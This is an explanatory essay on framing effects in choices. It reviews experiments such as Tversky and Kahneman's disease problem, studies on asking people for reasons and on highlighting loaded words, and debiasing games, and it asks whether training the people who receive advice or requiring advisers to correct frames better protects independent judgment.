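# Training people to recognize framing versus requiring advisers to correct it

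## What is a framing effect, and what are the two ways to counter it?

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by how something is presented. The frame is the presentation itself, which can be the wording or what the speaker stresses. All advisers, including doctors, pension advisers and AI systems, have to use frames. As Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues observe in *The Psychology of Framing* (2024), the same event can always be described in many ways, and a message has to use one of them. One way to counter framing effects is to train people who receive advice to notice frames and resist them. The other is to require advisers to correct the frames.

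In the best-known demonstration of a framing effect, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to combat it. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and a second group read the same story in terms of deaths.

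| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 people) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

Both rows describe the same pair of programs. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and a one-third chance of saving 600 also saves 200 on average. A person might reasonably prefer certainty when lives are at stake or a gamble on saving everyone, but either preference should produce the same majority in both rows. Instead, the share choosing the certain program fell from 72% to 22%, a framing gap of 50 percentage points. Because each student read only one wording, the gap describes groups, not individuals. Still, if the two groups were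 alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and it usually appears in later replications with a smaller gap.

A framing effect can occur even when most people choose the same option under both wordings. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) discuss an experiment by Takemura in which 54% of people gambled when the options were worded as gains and 81% when they were worded as losses. Takemura saw no framing effect, since most people gambled under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir count the 27-point difference as a framing effect. Their rule is better, because requiring the majority to switch would count a change from 55% to 45% but not a much larger one like Takemura's.

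Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and the wording changes that point. "Saved" sets it at 600 dead, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at nobody dead, so each death is a loss. The value function *v* flattens as gains grow, so saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600, or *v*(200) > ⅓*v*(600), and people choose the certain option. It also flattens as losses grow, so a certain loss of 400 feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, and people gamble. Kühberger's *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) gives the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992: a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size is worth −2.25 times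 that. Applied to lives, purely as an illustration, these values make the certain gain worth about 106 and the gamble over gains about 93. The certain loss is worth about −439 and the gamble over losses about −418. The factor of 2.25 reflects the greater weight of losses, but it multiplies both losses equally, so the reversal comes from the curvature of the value function. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes the certain gain even more attractive and the certain loss even more unattractive.

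### Two kinds of frame

The two versions of the disease problem are equivalence frames because they state the same facts, and either can be worked out from the other by subtraction. Similarly, ground beef that is 75% lean is also 25% fat, but in experiments reviewed by Flusberg and colleagues, people rated the meat as less greasy and better in quality when they saw the first label. Kühberger notes that prospect theory does little to explain this effect because the beef example involves no gamble. Framing effects evidently have more than one cause.

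An emphasis frame stresses some considerations over others, and competing emphasis frames are not logically equivalent. In August 2020 *The Economist* remarked that Americans liked their postal service despite its billions in losses. A reader replied that the post is a service, which costs money rather than losing it, and that nobody speaks of the army's losses. Flusberg and colleagues use the exchange to show how one institution can look like a failing business or a public good.

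This matters for any remedy because only equivalence frames have a logical test. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the principle behind it invariance. If a person would agree on reflection that two descriptions concern the same problem, both should lead that person to the same choice. The test doesn't require an expert to say which choice is right. A student who chooses the program with the certain outcome when it "saves 200" but rejects it when "400 will die" fails the test.

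A reader who turns against the postal service after hearing about its losses has not made an error. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) argues that emphasis frames do not violate invariance, because they bring a different consideration to bear, and that the new opinion may be deliberate. Some researchers also defend responses to equivalence frames, arguing that a speaker's choice of words carries information. In the beef example, a teacher can show shoppers how to subtract, or a regulator can require both numbers on the label, and anyone can check whether it helped. The postal service example is harder to correct because someone has to decide which considerations to include and when the list is long enough.

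It is not always obvious which of the two kinds a case belongs to. In American surveys of the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of people would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. These two wordings appear to be equivalent. People also favor more government help for "poor people" but oppose it for "people on welfare", and some scholars have treated this as the same sort of case. Druckman objects that many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups. Anyone who wants to correct a frame by adding an equivalent one must first establish that an equivalent exists.

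### A patient, a survival rate and two remedies

A doctor might tell a patient with lung cancer that, of every 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation therapy, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The doctor could, with equal accuracy, describe the same outcomes as deaths. Of every 100 people who have surgery, 10 die from the operation, 32 are dead within a year and 66 within five years. For radiation, the figures are 0, 23 and 78.

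In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) gave choices of this kind to 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% preferred radiation when they read survival rates and 44% when they read mortality rates, a framing gap of 26 points. The experienced physicians were no less susceptible than the patients. People evidently give more weight to a drop in the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than to a rise in survival from 90% to 100%.

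The first remedy, user-side training, is any warning, exercise or lesson meant to make people resist frames on their own. Here it would teach a patient who hears "90 survive" to ask how many die. The second, an adviser-side rule, requires the adviser to neutralize, balance or disclose a frame. In this case the doctor would have to state both the survival and death rates. Either way, the patient ends up with a second frame, an alternative description of the same choice. McNeil and colleagues suggested that awareness of these effects among physicians and patients could reduce bias.

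Druckman distinguishes the words a speaker uses from the listener's own understanding of the situation. A rule requiring advisers to correct framing changes the words, while training tries to change how the patient understands them. Training is harder because the patient must notice that the figure is one of a pair, work out the other, see whether it changes their preference, and settle any conflict. Tversky and Kahneman found that people are normally unaware that other frames exist, or that another frame might change their minds, so they seldom take the first step unprompted. Under the rule, the adviser takes the first two steps and the patient does the rest.

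How much a second frame helps depends on the problem. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions side by side. In one, 84% chose a certain $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both popular choices, and only 3% made neither. Together, the popular choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. The second frame is enough to settle that problem, but a person who has read both versions of the disease problem knows that the two preferences conflict and still has to decide which to give up.

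The cancer example runs in the opposite direction from the disease problem, since mentioning death drives people away from surgery, the option with the immediate risk. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people were misreading the mortality figures. When they repeated the study with 150 students in Milan, 81% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. Some of the students had added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, although the 32 already includes the 10. When Macchi and Zulato rewrote the figures so that they could properly be added (10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more), the framing effect disappeared. So a doctor could follow the rule fully by giving both sets of rates and still leave the patient with a false idea of the risks. A patient trained to ask for the mortality rate could misread the same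 figures.

Success in one consultation is also weak evidence that a remedy will work later. The patient may have forgotten the lesson by the next appointment. The next doctor may be skilled enough to slant the advice while stating every required number, or may ignore the rule where nobody can check. Separate evidence is needed on whether a remedy works immediately, whether it lasts, and whether it works when the adviser is skilled or unsupervised.

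### The three marks of independent judgment

Both remedies are supposed to protect independent judgment, which stays the same across equivalent descriptions, rests on reasons the person can give, and persists without the adviser. Experimenters can use the framing gap to test the first criterion, but a gap of zero may hide people who switch in opposite directions. Showing the same person both versions at different times is more reliable. Experimenters can test the second criterion by asking for the person's reasons, and the third by having the person make another choice without the adviser.

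A person can easily show one mark without the others. A patient whose doctor always states both the survival and mortality rates may choose consistently for years, then meet a surgeon who mentions only survival. If the patient never learned to ask for the mortality rate, the consistency depended on the first doctor's practice and won't continue with the surgeon.

Druckman reports an experiment in which consistency came from an even less promising source, party labels. With the usual neutral labels on the two programs, 68% of his students chose the certain program under the "save" wording and 24% under the "die" wording, a gap of 44 points. He then relabeled the programs as those of the Democrats and the Republicans. When the certain program carried the name of the student's own party, the shares were 74% and 59%, a gap of 15 points. When it carried the other party's name, they were 29% and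 18%, a gap of 11. Druckman reasonably regards a party label as relevant information, unlike the arbitrary difference between "save" and "die", but he concedes that people who rely on such a label may open themselves to manipulation by the party. Their choices are more consistent because they are following the party label, and nothing suggests that they would stay consistent without it.

People can also give reasons for their choices and still be inconsistent. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of their students to explain their choices in writing, and those students were no less prone to framing effects than the others. They could presumably defend a choice in whatever terms the frame supplied, saying that it is good to be sure of saving 200 people or that it is terrible to condemn 400.

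Training can give people a consistent habit without giving them reasons for it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would make the same choice in both versions of the cancer problem if they always converted the figures into one standard form, such as the survival rate. A patient trained to do this would choose consistently with any doctor or none. But a patient trained to count deaths instead would be just as consistent and might choose the other treatment. Unless patients can explain why one measure should decide the matter, the trainer has in effect chosen for them by choosing which measure to teach.

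The first mark does not apply to emphasis frames, because they have no equivalent description on which to test it. A reader persuaded that the postal service is a failing business can still be asked for reasons, and asked again a month later, when the persuader is gone. Good answers both times would be useful, but they could not show that the reader had heard enough of the other side.

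## Does warning people or asking for reasons reduce framing effects?

When people see only one wording of a choice, asking them for reasons or telling them to reflect does little to reduce framing effects. Explaining what a frame is and pointing out the loaded words has worked better, but the experiment that tested this included very few people whose answers depended on the wording. These are the easiest kinds of user-side training to provide, since a doctor or a survey company needs only a few sentences.

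The economist Vernon Smith suggested in 1985 that framing would influence people less often if they thought more about their choices. Others, including Richard Thaler, thought a frame was more like a visual illusion, which does not go away when the viewer concentrates.

### Asking for reasons

Early experiments seemed to support Smith. Miller and Fagley (1991) gave people the disease problem and several choices between money gambles, each in one wording, and asked half of them for a rationale. The wording had a significant effect only on those who gave none. Takemura (1994) found no framing effect in the disease problem among people who wrote out a justification. Sieck and Yates (1997) had some people write about the decision before making it, and the wording of the disease problem affected them less than it affected those who wrote nothing. By 1998 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard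 West treated it as already demonstrated that having to give a rationale reduces framing effects. Almashat and colleagues (2008) later asked young adults to list the advantages and disadvantages of each medical treatment before choosing, and this also reduced the effect.

LeBoeuf and Shafir reviewed the earlier studies and found them less convincing. Only two of Miller and Fagley's several problems showed a framing effect without a rationale, so there was little for a rationale to remove. When people had to give a rationale, one problem showed the effect, and it was neither of those two. Takemura succeeded in one experiment, but in his other, people who had to justify their choices showed a 27-point gap, which he discounted. Sieck and Yates reduced the effect only after making people spend 50 minutes on the problem, and even then the certain option was 18 points more popular under the "save"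 wording. In that time, people could have worked out the number of deaths or lost track of the original phrasing, and the result doesn't show which happened.

LeBoeuf and Shafir's own, larger test used seven framing problems and 365 Princeton undergraduates. Each student saw only one wording of any problem. Half had to give a brief rationale for every choice, which required them to think more. All of them also completed the need-for-cognition scale, 18 statements that measure how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median score.

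The wording made a clear difference in all seven problems. The results below are for the five in which students chose between two options.

| Problem | Choice counted | One wording | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | The gamble | Lives saved: 28% | Deaths: 68% |
| Money | An even chance of $300 or $500 over a certain $400 | As gains: 28% | As losses: 57% |
| Theater | Buying a $20 ticket | After losing a $20 ticket: 63% | After losing a $20 bill: 83% |
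| Election | Voting for Carl | Rival stands for the status quo: 39% | Carl stands for the status quo: 57% |
| Cancer treatment | Radiation over surgery | Survival rates: 27% | Mortality rates: 51% |

The theater and election problems are not pure equivalence frames, because more than the description changes, but LeBoeuf and Shafir regarded the change as immaterial. In the other two problems, students judged fairness. They rated a cut in real wages as less fair when it was described as a cut in nominal pay than as a raise smaller than inflation. When a tax rule was described as a benefit for families with more children, they tended to want a larger allowance per child for the poor than for the rich. When it was described as a surcharge on families with fewer children, they overwhelmingly wanted the reverse.

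If thinking reduces framing effects, the gap between wordings should be smaller among students who explained their answers or who enjoy thinking. For each problem, LeBoeuf and Shafir ran four tests for interactions among wording, giving a rationale and enjoyment of thinking. Only one of the 28 tests was significant, and it contradicted the prediction, because in the cancer problem students who gave a rationale showed a framing effect and those who gave none did not. Seven of the tests did not involve wording, which leaves one significant result in 21, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also scored how often each student's answers went the way the frame predicted. The average score was 0.63, compared with an expected 0.50 for students indifferent to wording, and scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with enjoyment of thinking.

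This is good evidence that a brief request for reasons, such as a form or a chatbot might add to a choice, does not reduce framing effects. It is weaker evidence against more demanding exercises. The Princeton students read the request together with the question, so they could choose first and explain afterward, while the studies by Almashat and colleagues and by Sieck and Yates made people write before choosing. What people are asked to write may matter too. Someone who has to list a disadvantage of an operation that 90 in 100 people survive will probably write that some people die, which is part of the mortality frame. Someone who only has to say why surgery seems better can answer without mentioning deaths.

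### Why thought needs a second frame

A person who reads that a program will save 200 people already sees each survivor as a gain, and any further thinking starts from that view. Weighing the certainty of saving 200 people against the risk of saving nobody does not bring to mind the 400 who will die. Someone who sees only one version of the choice also has no inconsistency to notice, however careful they are.

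Someone who sees the same problem in a second frame can recognize it, remember the earlier answer, notice that the new wording invites a different one, and decide whether to give it. People who like to think should be better at each of these steps. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this in their second study by giving 292 students both wordings of a disease problem and an election problem. Other tasks separated the two wordings by about 50 minutes for the disease problem and about 25 minutes for the election problem. The researchers also changed the names, so programs "A" and "B" became "Omega" and "Gamma".

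Here, students who scored high on need for cognition were more consistent than those who scored low. On the disease problem, 79% of the high scorers chose the same program both times, against 65% of the low scorers. On the election problem, the figures were 68% and 56%. About half of the high scorers (52%) were consistent on both problems, compared with a third of the low scorers.

However, LeBoeuf and Shafir found no difference between high and low scorers in how much the wording affected their answers to the first version of the disease problem they saw. Across all students, 25% gambled under the "save" wording and 57% under the "die" wording. This 32-point gap means that at least 32% of students would switch answers if they could come to each version fresh. Only 21% of the high scorers switched, presumably because some recognized the problem and repeated their earlier answer.

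Even when people are consistent in this way, their choice depends on which wording they read first. Suppose one careful student reads about lives saved, chooses the certain program, and sticks with it after reading the version about deaths. Another reads about deaths first, chooses the gamble, and sticks with that. Both are consistent, but they disagree only because they read the two versions in a different order. LeBoeuf and Shafir call the consistency of their high scorers an artifact of sorts.

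The advantage also depends on noticing the repetition. When Levin and colleagues (2002) put a week between the two versions of several problems, people who enjoy thinking were no more consistent than anyone else. People can also notice the repetition and still not know which answer is right. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare this to seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to switch between two orientations. Viewers who know about both orientations still can't see them as one, and people who know both descriptions of the disease problem may still be swayed by each in turn.

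Two results in *Decision framing* (Simon, Fagley and Halleran, 2004) look at first like exceptions. In a study of 206 people, asking for a reason made no difference, which agrees with the Princeton results, but people who both enjoyed thinking and had high math skill showed no framing effect. In a second study, of 257 people, the researchers asked some participants to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. The framing effect disappeared among those who did this and also enjoyed thinking.

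These exceptions fit the explanation fairly well, because people in both groups may have supplied the second frame for themselves. A numerate person who likes to think can easily subtract 200 from 600 without a prompt, and someone who rewrites "400 people will die" for a friend may well add that the other 200 will live. However, Simon and colleagues did not set out to show this, and showing that a subgroup has no effect requires a large subgroup. If the dividing lines fell near the middle, the group with no detected effect was about a quarter of each sample, or some 25 to 35 people for each wording. With so few people, a gap would have to reach roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the effect was smaller in these groups than that it was absent.

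*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) is a harder test for anyone who hopes that reflective people are immune. It reports two online experiments, one with 190 undergraduates and one with 316 paid workers, built on a financial copy of the disease problem. A $600 investment has gone bad, and the investor can either keep exactly a third of it for sure or take a one-third chance of keeping everything. The other version speaks of losing exactly two-thirds. The word "exactly" was there to stop people from reading "keep $200" as "keep at least $200". Participants also completed measures of need for cognition, of comfort with numbers, of willingness to consider evidence against their own beliefs, and of the ability to reject a tempting wrong answer. (A typical item of the last kind concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more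 than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, and the answer is five.)

In the first experiment, 75% took the certain option under the "keep" wording and 51% under the "lose" wording. In the second, 65% and 48% did. None of the measures predicted who would choose as the frame suggested once the analysis accounted for which frame people had seen, and the correlations across all 506 people lay between −0.05 and 0.08. Because each person made only one choice, it is unclear whether someone who took the certain $200 responded to the word "keep" or simply dislikes gambling. That noise can hide small differences but is unlikely to hide a large one. If the more reflective half of the sample had been unaffected by the wording and the other half had produced the entire gap, the correlation would have been around 0.15 to 0.2 in size. Reflective people may still have a weak advantage,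 and the paper puts the true relation somewhere between very small and small.

More thought can even strengthen framing effects. In *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, Igou and Bless (2007) investigated effortful, constructive thinking in three studies and counted framing effects among its drawbacks. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite research on health messages in which negative frames were better at encouraging people to get checked for disease, but only among those who enjoy thinking. This makes sense if thought mostly develops whatever the message supplies, because careful readers of a one-sided message would then absorb more of its slant.

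### Explaining frames and marking the words

A warning might work differently from a request for reasons, since it directs attention to the wording itself. An experiment on mood by Schwarz and Clore (1983) suggests how. People interviewed on rainy days said they were less satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on sunny days, but the difference vanished when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. Once people could attribute their low mood to the rain, they stopped treating it as information about their lives. Later work by Bless and Schwarz added that people must also see the influence as unwanted. Someone who is aware of a cue but takes the resulting feeling for their own spontaneous response has no reason to correct for it.

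In *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects*, Baumer, Polletta and colleagues (2015) tested whether explaining framing to people would reduce its effect on their opinions about the climate. Schuldt and colleagues had previously found that American Republicans were less likely to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change". Baumer and colleagues asked people recruited online whether the world's temperature "may have been going up" over the past century, "a phenomenon sometimes called global warming", or whether it "may have been changing", which the question called "climate change". Half of the participants first read a short explanation that frames organize facts, define what counts as a problem, and suggest causes and remedies. They then saw the question with its key phrases highlighted. No participant saw the other wording or learned that the survey included one.

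After excluding self-described centrists, the researchers analyzed 248 people, 179 liberals and 69 conservatives. Without the explanation, 43% of conservatives believed in global warming and 63% in climate change. Their average belief on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.82 under the first wording and 4.59 under the second. With the explanation and highlighting, the averages were 5.31 and 5.36, so the difference fell from 0.77 to 0.05. (The paper attributes the 4.59 to liberals, evidently by mistake, because the comparison is among conservatives.) People who saw the highlighting spent only about ten seconds longer on the opinion questions, which could easily be chance, so extra time for thought is unlikely to explain the smaller difference.

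The result is promising because the instruction was so short and because it concerned an emphasis frame. Druckman had argued that careful thought may not remove the effect of such frames, since a person can weigh all the considerations and still sensibly give most weight to the one the frame stresses. But 69 conservatives divided among four versions of the survey is only about 17 per version. If three or four of them had answered differently, the original 20-point gap would have disappeared even without the highlighting. Baumer and colleagues also asked how much responsibility the US government should bear for dealing with the problem, but the evidence there is weaker. Conservatives who saw the highlighting assigned the government more responsibility, but the test of whether highlighting reduced the effect of the wording among conservatives was not significant.

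Conservatives' average answers also rose with highlighting, by about 1.5 points under "global warming" and 0.8 under "climate change". If highlighting had only removed the influence of the wording, the two groups might instead have met somewhere between 3.82 and 4.59. Baumer and colleagues welcome the rise as a sign of less polarization and suggest that people were questioning their prior beliefs. They may be right, but the explanation of stereotypes and catchphrases may also have made some conservatives suspect that the researchers disapproved of skeptical answers. With such small groups, part of the rise could be luck. The instruction changed which answers people gave as well as how much those answers depended on the wording. Whether that is an improvement depends on people's reasons for their new answers, which the researchers did not ask for.

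It is also unclear what participants were thinking. Baumer and colleagues offer two possibilities. The highlighting may have helped people think of other ways to put the question by showing them where to look. Or it may have been enough for people to recognize that the question took one point of view among several. The researchers recommend interviewing participants to help decide between these possibilities.

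The method is limited in practice because someone has to choose the words to highlight. This is easy in a two-line survey question. But a long article can frame an issue through its examples, the authorities it quotes or what it leaves out, and an omission has no words to highlight. The participants in this experiment did not find the loaded words themselves, so the study provides little evidence about whether they could do so in the next text they read. Baumer and colleagues measured opinions once, in the same survey as the explanation, and left open whether highlighting would work on a message designed to persuade.

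### Do experts do better?

Years of training might reduce framing effects even if a few sentences of instruction do not. Philosophers are a good group to test because much of their work is examining arguments and imagining how a case would look if some detail were different. Many also already know the standard framing problems.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Participants judged a version of the disease problem with 800 lives at stake and a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown. One problem was worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people who will die. On the first problem they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "save" wording and 79% did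 under the "die" wording, a framing gap of 47 percentage points. Among the other academics, 43% and 83% did, a gap of 40 points. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, so the philosophers were about as susceptible to framing as the other academics.

Half of the participants were also asked to think of arguments for and against their first reaction, and to consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". They had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared, and could take as long as they liked. This instruction raised the typical time spent on the first problem from 45 seconds to 77, but participants' choices depended on the wording as much as without it. The sample was large enough that a drop in the gap from 47 points to about 30 would almost certainly have been detected, but a drop of a few points could have been missed.

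This result matters for the second-frame explanation because the instruction came close to telling people to produce a second frame. Apparently it is not enough to suggest that other descriptions exist. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not require anyone to write down an alternative, and a philosopher might have spent the extra half minute on the ethics of risk without calculating the number of deaths. Simon and colleagues, who had more success, made people write out the options in their own words. None of these studies compared the two instructions directly. An experiment that asked one group to think about other descriptions and another to write out the number of deaths would show how much the writing helps.

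Knowledge of framing effects did not help either. Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects and 13% claimed expertise, but neither group showed smaller effects. Nor did those who had held a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment. Only about 65 people claimed expertise, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. But there was no sign of one, and the experts had a good chance of recognizing the problem because the researchers had deliberately kept it close to the famous version.

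When the second problem used the opposite wording, both philosophers and other academics leaned toward the choices people had made under the first wording. The Princeton students had also tended to stick with their first answers. In this study, the second problem was about a different disaster with different numbers, so participants were carrying over something more general than a remembered choice, perhaps a policy of avoiding or accepting risk that the first frame had helped to set.

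Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same dependence on order in moral cases. In one, a person saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping someone in front of it through a trapdoor. Philosophy professors who specialize in ethics deal with arguments about these cases as part of their job, but 26% of those in the study rated the two cases as morally equal when they read the switch case first, and 56% did when they read it second.

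The examples experts have just read can affect even the principles they endorse. Philosophers in the same study were asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when done face to face than in a less personal way. Of those who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said face to face was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The other academics showed no detectable shift. The evidence is mixed, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier finding that the order of cases changed philosophers' support for another principle did not replicate. Still, the result is grounds for caution about treating a well-stated reason as proof that a judgment is independent, because people practiced in giving reasons may be good at finding one for whatever the frame suggested.

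Other professionals have done no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite work by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the disease problem than college students were, and experiments reviewed by LeBoeuf and Shafir found framing effects among financial planners. Giving people a financial stake in the outcome has not helped either. All of these experts lacked feedback. A physician or philosopher rarely finds out that a different wording would have changed their answer, so even long experience gives them little chance to learn from the mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback and social support, might reduce bias more effectively.

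## Does interactive debiasing training last, and does it reach framing?

Training that combines practice with personal feedback can reduce several biases for two or three months, and in one field study it improved a decision that students did not know was a test. There is much less evidence that it reduces framing effects. The games that produced the lasting results did not teach framing, and the best-known experiment that taught framing and tested people weeks later was too small to show whether the lesson worked.

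In 1982, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four methods for training people out of a bias. A trainer can warn them that it exists, explain which way it pushes their judgment, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. A patient choosing a cancer treatment might first learn that wording affects choices, and then that surgery tends to look better when described with survival rates than with mortality rates. To give feedback, which the physicians and philosophers lacked, a trainer would show the patient two of their own answers that conflict. Coaching would add strategies and more practice on unfamiliar problems. One-off warnings and explanations use only the first one or two of these methods.

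### What a player does

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a detective game that uses all four methods, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. The player searches for a missing neighbor whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, has committed fraud. Over three episodes, the player decides what to look for and how to interpret people's behavior. Eight of these decisions test for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes.

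After each episode, experts explain the biases, suggest ways to avoid them, and give examples of professionals who showed them, such as the intelligence analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The player then learns how biased their own decisions were and how they could have done better. They do practice problems with immediate feedback before the story continues.

In one type of problem, a cake turns out well although the cook replaced the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour. The player has to test whether the honey was responsible. Going back to sugar while keeping the margarine and brown flour is a better test than baking another cake with honey. In another, the player has to find out whether someone is an extravert, and learns to ask questions that could reveal an introvert. A third teaches the player to test a rule of the form "if P, then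 Q" by looking for a P without a Q. All three reward the player for seeking evidence that could prove an idea wrong.

A sequel, *Missing: The Final Secret*, covers other biases. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) gives examples of the game's questions, such as whether a falling stock is more likely to rise or fall the next day, and which of two kinds of fish is more common in a lake, judging from a small catch and a large one. Players who give biased answers get extra practice questions, up to 16 in all.

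These games can easily give immediate feedback because a single answer can be wrong. Framing is harder to teach this way because a player who chooses the certain program after reading that it saves 200 people hasn't made a mistake the game could mark. The game would have to present the other wording later, after the player had stopped thinking about the first, and then show the two answers together.

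### How long the benefit lasts

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared each game, which took about an hour, with a 30-minute instructional video about the same biases. In both experiments, people in Pittsburgh took a test of bias, played the game or watched the video once, and immediately took another version of the test. They took a third version online 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The first experiment had 243 participants in the laboratory and 196 at the follow-up, and the second had 238 and 192.

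The first game and video covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behavior by their character when the situation is responsible). The second pair covered anchoring (relying too much on the first number one considers), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming others think and feel as one does). Neither pair covered framing. The American intelligence research agency that paid for the work chose biases it considered important in intelligence analysis.

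| Training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

Both games kept about three-quarters of their initial benefit, which is impressive for a single hour of training. Their advantage over videos was clear in the first experiment, but in the second it was no longer statistically significant after 12 weeks.

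The researchers also tested whether people could recognize examples of the biases and tell them apart. The videos improved this skill more than the games did. In the first experiment, recognition scores rose from about 35 out of 100 to 69 for people who watched the video and 59 for those who played the game, although the players showed less bias in their own answers. Eight weeks later, both groups had fallen back to around 50. A course that teaches people to identify frames in examples could therefore produce excellent exam results without improving their choices as much.

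Morewedge and colleagues did not include an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which even people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased when retested eight weeks later. People who had played debiasing games improved more, so practice with the tests is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. Yoon and colleagues included a group that only took a five-minute break between tests. Training reduced bias more than the break did, even when people only watched someone else's game on their own screen, but these tests took place on the same day.

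Korteling and colleagues looked for every experiment that had measured the effects of debiasing training at least two weeks later, and found 17 in 12 articles. Most of the game experiments showed a lasting benefit, and in three of the four studies that compared playing once with playing twice, playing twice worked better. Among the exceptions was an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a game alone and a slideshow alone both lost much of their effect within four weeks, while the two together did not. The longest delay was 12 weeks, and Korteling and colleagues recommend studies lasting at least a year. Someone who makes a serious medical or financial decision every few years would need the benefit to last for years.

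### Using the lesson elsewhere

A lasting improvement has limited value if it appears only on tests that resemble the training. The first *Missing* game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and Morewedge and colleagues tested them on those three and three others. Immediately after playing, people had improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and untaught forms. After eight weeks, the improvement was 0.24 standard deviations on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. Players had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles. But the questionnaires came from the researchers who had trained them, and players could easily guess what the questions were about.

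Sellier and colleagues removed that clue. Business students at HEC Paris signed up for a free session with the first game, supposedly to improve their managerial decision-making. They also had to solve a case about a car racing team in one of their regular courses. Different staff ran the game and the course, and nobody told the students they were connected. Because students picked different dates for the game, 182 of the 290 in the analysis had played it before seeing the case, and 108 had not.

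The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The student decides whether a team should race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a guaranteed cost. A graph of the temperatures at which engines failed in earlier races suggests no clear pattern on its own. Students can see that failure is almost certain in the cold weather on race day only if they compare it with a second graph, which shows the races without failures.

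In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the untrained students chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, a reduction of about 19%. The article originally gave the reduction as 29%, which does not match its own percentages, and the journal's abstract now says 19%. With this number of students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

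Since the students picked their own dates, better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. The trained students did score somewhat higher on a short test of cognitive reflection, though the training itself may have helped with that. Sellier and colleagues found that the difference in decisions remained after they adjusted for reflection scores and grades. Among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, 48% of the trained and 73% of the untrained chose to race, which makes it less likely that early sign-ups explain the result.

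The field study is less informative about how long the benefit lasts. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race. That was only nine points lower than in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be chance. Sellier and colleagues point out that it was also not significantly worse than the 57% among students who had played more recently.

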